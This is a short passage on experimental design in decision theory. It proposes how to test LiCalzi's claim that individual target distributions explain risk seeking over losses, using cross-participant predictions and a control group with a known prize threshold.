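
LiCalzi suspects that some experiments found no risk seeking over losses because they ignored differences between people's targets. If he is right, a test should find that people whose declared density rises over a range of losses gamble there, while people whose density falls there do not.

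An experimenter could collect complete goal distributions, wait a week, and then offer real choices with known odds. Predicting those choices better than chance from the declared curves would not be enough, because most people prefer more money to less and any increasing curve predicts that. The experimenter should also try to predict each person's choices from another participant's curve. If those predictions are as accurate as the ones from the person's own curve, the experimenter has learned nothing about individual differences from the declarations.

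The experimenter could set the goal for a control group by offering each participant a fixed prize if their outcome reaches a number drawn from a distribution they have seen. That distribution is the correct value function for anyone who wants only the prize. Mismatches between this group's choices and that function would show how many errors to expect from people who know their goal distribution exactly.
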